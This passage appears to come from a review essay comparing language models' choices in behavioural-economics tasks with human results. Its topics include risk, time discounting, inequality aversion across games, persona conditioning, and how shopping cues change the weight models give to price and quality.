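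A λ of 1 may be less unusual than it looks. The gains and losses covered the same range, and Walasek and Stewart found no loss aversion in people when the ranges matched. Tak and colleagues compared the model with published human results, not with people who had faced the same gambles.

Reasoning did not remove every oddity. One task offered a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most models chose the known urn almost every time. People also tend to prefer the known urn, but much less uniformly, so the perfect scores for ambiguity aversion in Bini and colleagues' study match human behaviour only in direction.

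People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists call this the endowment effect and often attribute it to loss aversion. Every model that Tak and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3-4B, for example, would pay an average of $7.89 for everyday items such as a mug or a travel umbrella but would sell them for $5.17. In case selling implied that the item was unwanted, the researchers also tried a version in which the item was a gift and someone else asked to buy it. The average asking price was even lower, at $4.13.

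Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them ask for a fair price instead of the best one, but a fair price should be the same for buyer and seller. Paying more as a buyer and asking less as a seller looks more like deference to the other side, which would fit with the bargaining models that offered generous shares and accepted tiny ones.

### When expected value leaves a tie

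Several differences between the two studies could explain their results. The models in Bini and colleagues' study had no reasoning mode, and the answer format required them to choose an option before explaining it. The questions were also among the most famous in psychology and very likely appeared in the models' training data, along with the usual human answers. Qwen3-4B is newer, reasoned in writing before it chose, and was given combinations of numbers that were probably not in its training data.

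The studies also differ in whether the options have equal expected values. In Kahneman and Tversky's question, a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000 have the same expected value, as do $5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 in their probability-weighting question. The two urns are also equal for anyone with no reason to expect more balls of one colour. A chooser who maximises expected value has no preference in these cases, so any preference must come from something else. In Tak and colleagues' choices between a sure sum and a gamble, the expected values always differed by at least 5%.

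A model could therefore choose the option with the higher expected value and give the human answer only when the options tie, in which case both studies would be right. This can't explain the results on loss aversion, where reasoning or familiarity with the question seems more likely to matter. A direct test would be to ask one model both sets of questions, with reasoning on and off.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) provides some support for this account, because every choice in the experiment was a tie in expected value. The options were a certain half point, an even chance of one point, and a one-in-four chance of two points. Payne put them into stories about sport, business and international crises, each with a gain version and a loss version. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version.

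Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2. The table shows the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so a positive number means the model took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. Each model answered each version 25 times.

| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
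|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.68 | +1.80 | +1.84 | +1.40 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.56 | +0.64 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.37 | −0.52 |

Reasoning made no systematic difference. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out the expected values about 85% of the time. In one published answer, it noted that all three options had the same expected value, then chose the middle one because it offered credible deterrence without much danger of escalation. We would expect this from a model that maximised expected value and needed another reason to break a tie.

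Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts the models' choices, but the largest effect may have a simpler explanation. In the gain version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so half a point is useless. A coach who cared only about winning would have good reason to play safe in the first and gamble in the second. Kahneman and Tversky's effect is different because it appears even when the two versions lead to the same outcomes.

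All five models took more risks in the loss versions of the two security crises, which is better evidence for prospect theory. The career scenario is evidence against it, since every model took fewer risks when facing a loss. Wording also mattered. In the border dispute, the models chose the middle option in 75% of answers to the loss version and 32% of answers to the gain version. The gap narrowed to 69% and 57% when Payne translated the story into French.

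Payne then replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, and GPT-4o and o3 declared the options equal every time. Payne takes this as a sign that the bias is in the language of the scenarios. However, o3's published solutions use a linear value function that apparently came with the problem, and such a function makes options with equal expected values equal by definition. The models calculated correctly, but the test could not show a preference about risk.

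### The same lotteries for people and models

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared models with people who had faced the same gambles. They had lottery choices from 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the model to choose as that person. They then fitted the utility function

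U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

An *r* of zero means indifference to risk, and a higher *r* means more aversion to it.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One of the Sydney lotteries paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. Someone with the average Sydney resident's *r* would value it the same as a sure 7.3. With GPT-4o's average *r*, the equivalent sure amount is only 1.7, and with o1-mini's it is 5.6.

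In Song and colleagues' study, o1-mini had a lower *r* than GPT-4o in every city, although the difference in Dhaka was negligible. o1-mini was also less risk-averse than the people of Hong Kong, which is an exception to the study's conclusion that both models are more risk-averse than people. The lower *r* for o1-mini agrees with Tak and colleagues' finding that reasoning moves choices towards expected value. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, which answered without reasoning, were all risk-averse.

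If this is right, o1-mini may look more human in three cities mainly because GPT-4o is so cautious. In Hong Kong, where people were the most cautious, o1-mini was less cautious than they were. This explanation is tentative because the two models differ in more than reasoning.

GPT-4o put the four cities in the same order as the human data, but the lotteries differed between surveys, which might explain the order. Sydney and Hong Kong allow a fairer comparison because Hong Kong's lotteries were Sydney's with every payoff multiplied by 100, and under this utility function that scaling doesn't change the result. People in Hong Kong were more risk-averse than people in Sydney. GPT-4o reproduced that difference, while o1-mini reversed it.

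Prompts in Chinese made the match worse, even though most people in Hong Kong and Nanjing had answered in Chinese. GPT-4o's *r* for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with 0.13 for the real residents. Song and colleagues suggest that the cause is training mostly on English text. Translating a prompt changed GPT-4o's apparent attitude to risk by more than the difference between any two of the four human populations, except Hong Kong and Nanjing.

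### Discounting the future

To describe choices about waiting, economists multiply a future reward by a discount function D(t), which falls as the delay *t* grows. Two forms are common:

exponential: D(t) = δᵗ

hyperbolic: D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first days reduce it by the largest proportion, which can make people change their minds. If a person's discount rate *k* is 0.013 per day, a typical human value, $100 in 60 days is worth $56 to her now, so she would rather have $60 today. If both payments come 180 days later, the $60 is worth $18 now and the $100 is worth $24, so she prefers to wait for the $100. An exponential discounter would never switch, because only the 60-day gap between the payments matters to her.

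In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard 27-item questionnaire that estimates the discount rate *k*. The estimate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, well below the human 0.013. At 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today, while at 0.013 it is worth $17. The models are more patient than humans, but they still discount the payment much more than a 5% interest rate would, at which it would be worth about $95 today.

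The questionnaire comes from a study of heroin users, who discounted the future about twice as steeply as other people. When the Qwen models answered as a heroin user, their discount rate *k* rose by about 60%, but they were still more patient than ordinary people.

These low rates are hard to reconcile with the answers Bini and colleagues collected. Their question on hyperbolic discounting adapts a famous example in which someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this human pattern every time. Under the hyperbolic formula, taking the $100 now requires a *k* above 0.1, about 60 times what the questionnaire found for Claude and Gemini. The two studies probably used different versions of these models, but familiarity with the example seems a more likely explanation for the answers than impatience.

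A questionnaire also returns a *k* whether or not a discount function describes the choices well. Tak and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the delay *d* and the premium *m*, the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the sooner one. They fitted the equation

log odds of waiting = c + ud + vm

The model is indifferent when *m* = −(*c* + *ud*)/*v*. If it discounts delayed rewards as humans do, *u* is negative and *v* is positive, so longer delays require larger premiums.

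Qwen3-8B followed this pattern with reasoning on and off, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. A human-style discount function therefore describes its choices reasonably well. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, which neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting allows. Most of the other models Tak and colleagues tested did not fit either, including some with reasoning on.

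Even when the discount function fits a model's choices, the model's reasoning can look unlike impatience. Asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen3-8B considered what the $100 could earn overnight. It judged 5% a day unrealistic, went back and forth because the prompt gave no interest rate, and answered "Indifferent". A person may take the money today because waiting is unpleasant or because she needs it. A language model doesn't wait, so its reason for discounting must come from something else, such as a finance formula or an idea of what people usually do.

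Prompts can supply such a reason. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under instructions to favour the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 Mini chose later rewards when told to favour the future. They only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. The models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to favour the future when deciding as an AI.

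### Holding out for a better job

Cook and colleagues used a more realistic test of patience, based on a model of job search that the economist John McCall published in 1970. In each period, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer. She can accept it permanently, or reject it, live on a benefit *c*, and see another offer in the next period. Her best plan is to accept any wage above a reservation wage *R*, which satisfies

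R = c + δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − R, 0)]

The last term is the average amount by which the next offer *w* exceeds *R*, counting lower offers as zero. A patient worker gives more weight to the future, so she holds out for a higher offer.

For example, suppose there is no benefit and offers are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The last term is then (100 − R)²/200. A worker who accepts anything above $50 has a δ of 0.8 per period, and one who accepts only offers above $80 has a δ of about 0.98. A researcher can therefore infer δ from which offers a chooser accepts.

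Cook and colleagues inferred the models' discount factors in this way, but found the answers harder to reconcile with stable preferences than the models' offers in the dictator game. The task is also more demanding. A low reservation wage could reflect impatience, a dislike of risk, or a poor estimate of the chance of a better offer. If a model misjudges that chance, its implied δ partly reflects the mistake.

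### Deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues designed a test in which patience should not matter. A model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version without reasoning mode, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. The order of the options determined its choice, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

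Of the 30 models in this test, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. For the other models, choosing the larger, later sum isn't reliable evidence of patience, because they might choose it even when it would arrive too late.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the Qwen model's internal activity arranged deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries, so the failure was not due to missing information. The parts that most affected the model's choice between short-term and long-term options were in layers 17 to 35 of its 36 layers. A simple classifier could identify the preference from layer 26 with 99% accuracy.

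Steering worked best a little earlier in the model, at layer 22, where adding a vector made a long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one. The same method had much less effect at layer 26, and stronger steering made the text worse. The researchers could push the model towards the long or short term, but without steering, the deadline had little effect on the model's choices even though the model represented it clearly.

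## Whether preferences measured in one task predict choices in another

A preference should carry over to new tasks, so the test of a fitted parameter is whether it predicts choices in them. A discount rate estimated from a questionnaire, for example, can be a poor guide to what an AI model does under a deadline. The same problem can affect any fitted parameter in behavioural economics. With enough free parameters, a utility function can fit almost any set of choices in one game. If the fitted dislike of inequality then fails to predict choices in the next game, it described behaviour in the first game rather than a preference of the chooser.

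### People in four games

Human preferences measured in one task don't readily predict choices in another. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010; journal version 2011) had the same people play four games for money. They measured Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties for each person, then checked whether the penalties predicted that person's other decisions.

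The smallest offer a person would accept in the ultimatum game gave her α, the penalty for having less than the other player. For β, the penalty for having more, the researchers used a modified dictator game. Each person chose repeatedly between £20 for herself with nothing for the other player, and £*x* for both. Someone who is indifferent at *x* has

20 − 20β = x, so β = 1 − x/20

A person who would give up the £20 for £11 each, but no less, has a β of 0.45. The remaining decisions were an ultimatum offer, a contribution to a two-player public good, and the first and second moves in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. The table covers the 61 people whose answers gave clear estimates, but its first row leaves out two who offered more than half.

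| Decision | Penalty that predicts it | People with that penalty | People who did it | Rate among those with the penalty | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first player | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
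| Defect after the first player cooperates | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

In the first three rows, the formula predicts the totals roughly correctly but barely predicts what each person will do. In the last row, it badly underestimates how many people defect but predicts somewhat better who they are. If a different group had played each game, as in most earlier tests, only the totals could have been checked, and the theory would have looked fairly successful.

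Participants who repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and larger contributions (0.41), so the choices weren't random. Twenty of the 61 were consistently cooperative or consistently uncooperative across these decisions, which inequality aversion doesn't explain. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula captures different motives in different games, such as reciprocity in one and a concern for equal shares in another, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

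### Separating preferences from mistakes

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, put the same question to language models. Their Preference-Behavior Model has one set of parameters for what a chooser values and another for how well it acts on those values. If X is the chooser's total earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental outcome, then

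U = (1/10) × { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE }

The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much the chooser cares about money, the gap between the players, and the environment. Their absolute values add to 1, and a negative *q* means the chooser likes inequality. The altruism share *a* divides the concern for money between the two players, from 0, where the chooser cares only about its own money, to 1, where it cares only about the partner's. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, only sets the scale.

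Five more parameters describe the chooser's behaviour. It may discount later rounds by a factor δ. With probability ω it looks only at the current round. Its precision determines how reliably it picks the option it values most, much as a low temperature does in softmax. It may have a bias *b* towards repeating its last choice. And with probability ε it lapses and picks any of the 11 possible actions at random. The chance of an action *x* is

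P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)F(x) + ωG(x)] + ε/11

Here F(*x*) is the chance of *x* when the chooser plans to the end of the game, and G(*x*) is the chance of *x* when it considers only the current round.

An example shows why both sets are needed. Suppose that each token contributed to a public good costs the contributor 0.4 tokens, after her own return, and gives her partner 0.6. In the second and last round, the partner contributes half as much as she did in the first. If she looks only at the first round, she contributes when

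−0.4(1 − a) + 0.6a > 0, or a > 0.4

If she looks ahead, she also counts the partner's half-token, which returns 0.3 to her and costs the partner 0.2. She now contributes when

−0.1(1 − a) + 0.4a > 0, or a > 0.2

A short-sighted player with an *a* of 0.3 contributes nothing. An economist who assumes that everyone plans ahead would conclude that her *a* is below 0.2, mistaking short-sightedness for selfishness. A one-round game can distinguish the two. If a token costs the player 0.2 and gives her partner 0.6, she contributes when her *a* is above 0.25, so the short-sighted player would contribute and the selfish one wouldn't.

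For this reason, Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to five, along with the costs, returns and starting wealth, across 500 scenarios per game. They also told each model the rule its scripted partner would follow. This removes most of the guesswork about what the model expected of its partner, which had made the bargaining results hard to interpret. Even so, they warn that joint estimation may not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes.

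### Generous in questionnaires, selfish in games

Gemma 4 (31B), Qwen 3.8 (27B) and Meta's Muse Glimmer (30B) played three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. The first was a public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, both players could lose part of the money they kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that regrew slowly and collapsed if they took too much. Each game also had an environmental outcome, which appeared in the prompt separately from the money. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harmed the environment, so a model couldn't help its partner and the environment with the same choice.

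The models also answered 15 elicitation tasks, ten established instruments from economics and psychology and five new ones. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens for itself and either a donation to an environmental cause or the cancellation of EU emission permits. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers but left out the parameters for planning, discounting and repetition, because each question was a single decision.

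When nobody told the models what to value, the estimates from the elicitation tasks differed from those from the games. In the elicitation tasks, all three models had an *a* of about one half, so they valued a token for the recipient as much as one for themselves. This matches the equal weights that Xie and colleagues found for commercial chatbots. But *a* was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment was high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games. It was near zero for every model in the shared-resource game, and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. The weight on inequality was close to zero throughout.

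The difference in *a* greatly changes the predicted contribution. If a contributed token costs the model 0.4 tokens and gives its partner 0.8, a model that cares only about money should contribute everything when *a* is one half and nothing when *a* is zero. In the last round, every model in every game still earned more for itself than its elicitation answers predicted. Poor planning doesn't explain this gap, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

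Abels and colleagues do not settle what causes the gap. One possible cause is that dividing tokens with a passive stranger is recognisably about generosity, while a game with rounds, returns and a partner's strategy seems more like a problem to solve. They used only one description of each game, so some of the gap could also come from wording, which had large effects on dictator game offers.

### Carrying a preference from one game to another

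The researchers then gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. One cared only about the environment, and another cared about its own earnings and wanted the gap between the players to be as large as possible. The instructions implied specific values of *m*, *a*, *q* and *e* for every persona except one that cared about nothing. The fitted values correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the shared-resource game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks.

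These correlations make the results look slightly better than they are, because they pool all four parameters and many of the targets are extreme. The models followed extreme instructions well but distinguished poorly between moderate ones. In the games, the estimated weight on money averaged 0.47 for personas with an intended weight of one third and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of one half. Some instructions also worked in one setting but not in another. The persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

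Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios in a game and used it to predict the rest. Letting the preferences differ from the persona's instructions improved accuracy on all six measures in every game, even compared with a version that held preferences to the instructions but could also adjust its behavioural parameters. This suggests that the departures from the instructions were at least partly systematic. Assuming perfect planning and almost no errors generally made the predictions worse.

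Next, they used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict another game without refitting, and compared the predictions with those of an ideal planner that followed the persona's instructions exactly. In most of the 18 combinations of model and pair of games, the transferred parameters predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the planner did. The exceptions were Qwen in the shared-resource game, and Muse when the parameters were transferred from that game to the public goods game. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best for every model, perhaps because that game has features of both of the others. Predictions of overall outcomes, such as each player's earnings, were less reliable and got worse whenever the parameters were transferred from the shared-resource game to the public goods game.

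Preference estimates from one game usually predicted behaviour in another game better than estimates from the elicitation tasks did, especially for the weights on money and the environment. For altruism, both types of estimate predicted behaviour about equally well for Gemma and Qwen.

This is good evidence that the fitted parameters describe more than a single game. It is weaker evidence that the models have preferences of their own, because each persona had the same instructions in every game. A model told to care only about its own earnings will probably look selfish in all three. The ideal planner is also easy to outperform on some measures, since it assigns almost all probability to its top choice. Without personas, the low altruism still carried over between games, but that comparison covers only three models.

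*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) separates a preference given to a model from the model's own more directly. Social value orientation is a score for how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs, based on a short set of sharing choices. The study used a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take 75% of a growing pot. In an earlier experiment with more than 300 people, those with more prosocial scores cooperated more.

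When the researchers gave eight language models these people's scores, the models also passed more often as the score rose, except on the last turn of a version in which passing left both players with nothing. There, models given prosocial profiles were slightly more likely to take the money, as someone who cares about the other player should. The models could work out what a prosocial person would do, even though their own scores changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options.

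Even with the human scores, the models often played differently from people. In the version that could end with nothing, random choices came closer to the human results than six of the eight models did.

### Preferring an outcome and working for it

People often work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do the same. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the rest, so the preferences were highly consistent within the task.

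The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each pair of entries had one written for an outcome the model had ranked high and one written for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which was which. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

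The models could have done better work. Asking the model to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time, and calling it "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61% of the time. Outcomes also had some effect, since entries written when winning would fund something harmful beat entries with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained all the models to avoid, so this result doesn't depend on any model's own ranking.

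Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that an outcome motivates a model. Their result seems convincing for writing quality, although they didn't test people, who might not write a better essay for an imaginary donation either. Other behaviour may follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusal patterns, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

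Some of the disagreement between tasks may come from forcing models to choose when they have no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with their choices in specific dilemmas. The correlation improved substantially when models could decline to endorse either value, because this removed weak preferences. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, they often did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. How well a model's endorsed values match its choices therefore depends partly on which answers the researcher allows.

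### Are people more consistent?

The weak results for people and the strong correlations for personas are not a fair basis for concluding that models are more consistent than people, nor is the gap between questionnaires and games a fair basis for concluding the opposite. Blanco and colleagues tested whether people who were more averse to inequality than others in one game were also more averse in the next. Abels and colleagues' main result without personas is that the same three models all became more selfish when they moved from questionnaires to games. A group of people could also all become more selfish while keeping the same ranking from least to most averse to inequality.

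The amount of data differs too. Blanco and colleagues had each participant play each game once, while Abels and colleagues had up to 1,400 plays per game for each model and persona. Single choices are noisy, which makes real consistency harder to detect. If the same stable disposition accounted for half of the variation in each of two games, the correlation between single choices would be only 0.5. But noise can't easily explain correlations near zero, such as the −0.03 between people's α and their willingness to cooperate first.

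People also look more consistent across games when they are described differently. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a language model numerical traits and searched for the combination that best reproduced each person's choices. They studied 1,734 people who had played at least five roles in economic games. For almost everyone, traits fitted to a person's other games predicted the left-out game well compared with machine-learning models trained on the same people. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to match human behaviour closely across the games, without altruism or fairness. The inequality-aversion formula may therefore be partly responsible for the failure that Blanco and colleagues found.

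In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from people's records in one type of game and used them to simulate groups playing another. The predictions were sometimes worse with the profiles than without them.

The models' shift towards selfishness in games might have a human counterpart. Blanco and colleagues cite the economist Colin Camerer's suggestion that people take more care of a partner who can't look after herself than of one who can. The recipients in the elicitation tasks were passive, while the partners in the games made choices and earned their own money. So people given both sets of tasks might also become less generous in the games, though it would be surprising if the average person went from valuing a stranger's money as much as her own to ignoring it.

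The closest comparison so far uses social value orientation, and it favours people. Their scores were associated with cooperation in the centipede game, while the models' scores depended on the prompt. A fair test would give people and models the same questionnaires and games, collect repeated choices from both, and use a different utility function. Rearranged into Fehr and Schmidt's terms, Abels and colleagues' formula makes β (aversion to having more than others) larger than α (aversion to having less) by exactly 2*a*. It therefore can't describe people who mind having less more than they mind having more, as most of Blanco and colleagues' participants did.

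## Context and the weight given to price and quality

Choices can also change when only the setting differs. A shopper who compares jam prices in a supermarket may barely look at them in a farm shop. Context affects language models too, but that doesn't show that it affects them in the same way as people. Formulas like prospect theory's are of little help here, because they describe choices without offering a separate way to check the steps behind them. A recent theory of human choice specifies those steps, and researchers have tested language models against it.

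### Buying jam and enjoying jam

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, propose that people first work out what kind of problem they face. For example, people read an ambiguous mark halfway between an A and an H as an A in "C_T" and as an H in "T_E", because they are looking for a familiar word. Similarly, a shopper matches her situation to a category of decisions she has made before. The category sets how much attention she pays to each feature of the options, and she picks the best option given that attention. Her tastes and information stay the same throughout.

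The theory has two categories for jam. In "buying", she attends fully to price and only partly to quality. In "consuming", she does the reverse. If *q* is the pleasure a jar gives her, *p* is its price and η is the value she puts on a dollar, she values the jar at

αq − ηp if she sees the choice as buying

q − αηp if she sees it as consuming

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures partial attention. It is unrelated to the earlier α, which measured dislike of having less than others. If α is 1, both formulas become q − ηp, the ordinary trade-off between quality and price.

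Suppose α is one half and she measures pleasure in dollars, so η is 1. A standard jar costs $4 and gives her $10 worth of pleasure. A fancy jar costs $8 and gives her $15 worth.

| | Standard jar | Fancy jar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 | Standard |
| Consuming | 10 − 2 = 8 | 15 − 4 = 11 | Fancy |
| Full attention | 10 − 4 = 6 | 15 − 8 = 7 | Fancy |

The fancy jar would give her $5 more pleasure and costs $4 more. When buying, she counts only half of the extra pleasure, $2.50, which is less than the extra cost, so she leaves the jar on the shelf. When consuming, she counts all of the extra pleasure but only half of the extra cost, $2.

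Whether a consumer sees a choice as buying or consuming depends on the setting and her past experience. Bordalo and colleagues place settings on a scale from 0, typical of buying, to 1, typical of consuming. She sees the choice as buying if the setting falls below a threshold. The threshold is one half if she has had both kinds of experience equally often, and it rises with more experience of buying. Someone who grew up poor may therefore keep watching prices after her income has risen.

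The theory also explains some well-known oddities. Suppose someone opens a bottle of wine that she bought for $20 and could now sell for $75. If asked what drinking it costs her, she will often say that it costs nothing, or that it costs $20. The theory's explanation is that she gives little thought to price if she sees herself as consuming the wine, and thinks of the price she paid if she sees herself as buying it. She leaves out the rise in value because neither view brings it to mind.

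Pleasant surroundings should make people give quality more weight relative to price, which should lead them to choose the better product. This intermediate change in weight makes the theory one of process. As evidence, Bordalo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kirk Wakefield and Jeffrey Inman, who found that people were less sensitive to price when they saw a purchase as a pleasure than when they saw it as practical.

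### Testing the theory on language models

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models against the theory, which Shleifer had helped develop. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury, and paired neighbouring versions. One pair was a graphite fishing reel at $29.99 and an aluminium one at $69.99. GPT 5.4 rated the quality of each version from 0 to 100 based on its description, without seeing the price.

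Each prompt came from a shopper who asked which of two products to choose. In most prompts, the shopper also gave a cue that suggested either pleasure or practicality, which the researchers call "hedonic" and "functional" cues. There were five pairs of cues.

| Subject of the cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious, and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn-out item without overpaying |
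| Type of shop | A specialist page with staff picks and notes on quality | A marketplace page sorted by price |
| Source of money | A gift card | A checking account |
| Justification | A small treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience of using it | How to complete the purchase, and the trade-offs involved |

Including a neutral version and both orders of the options, this set had 8,800 questions. Two more sets measured how strongly the models responded to price and quality. The price sweep multiplied the premium product's price by each of ten factors between one and two, without changing its description. The quality sweep kept prices fixed and used five descriptions of slightly different quality. Together, the three sets contained about 140,000 questions.

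Every model chose the premium product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect, making premium choices about three and a half times as common. The source of money had the smallest effect, increasing them by 36%. Without any cue, the models leaned towards premium products, so most of the gap came from practical cues reducing premium choices.

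### The interaction term

These results don't show that the weights on price and quality changed, because a pleasure cue might instead give the premium product a fixed bonus regardless of its price or quality.

To separate the two possibilities, Sun and colleagues ran a regression on the gap between the logits of the premium and standard options. One term measures the overall shift from a pleasure cue. Another measures how much the gap responds to price (or quality) after a practical cue, and the interaction term measures how much that response changes after a pleasure cue.

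Suppose that doubling the premium product's price lowers its lead by 1 logit after a practical cue but by only 0.6 after a pleasure cue. The interaction is then +0.4 per doubling, meaning the model is less sensitive to price after the pleasure cue. In the quality sweep, a positive interaction means the model is more sensitive to quality after the pleasure cue. The theory predicts a positive interaction in both sweeps.

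The analysis excluded GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their logits aren't available. Testing the other ten models with five pairs of cues gave 50 combinations. Sensitivity to price and sensitivity to quality both shifted as predicted in 26% of these combinations, just one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. If each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, both would shift as predicted in 25% of combinations by chance.

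All ten models still preferred lower prices and higher quality after both kinds of cue, so they weren't choosing at random. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium option's price to the standard option's made the models choose the premium option 15 percentage points less often, and doubling the same ratio for quality scores made them choose it 44 points more often.

No model shifted as predicted for every cue. The type of shop produced the predicted shift in six of the ten models, the most of any cue. The reason for shopping produced it in none, even though its practical version mentions overpaying. When Sun and colleagues averaged across models, only the focus cue significantly shifted sensitivity to both price and quality. When they averaged across cues, four of the ten models showed the predicted pattern.

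The 62% is hard to interpret because, if only one sensitivity shifted as predicted, both moved in the same direction. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes reflects differences in scale. Some people choose more randomly than others, which shrinks all their estimated weights "in tandem". A cue could likewise make a model's choices more or less random without changing how it weighs price against quality.

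The relative weight on quality could also rise while both sensitivities fall. If price sensitivity drops from 1 to 0.5 and quality sensitivity from 2 to 1.8, quality goes from counting twice as much as price to counting 3.6 times as much. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but this combination would be among the 62%. The relative weight on quality certainly rose in 26% of combinations and certainly fell in 12%. For the rest, the counts don't show which way it went.

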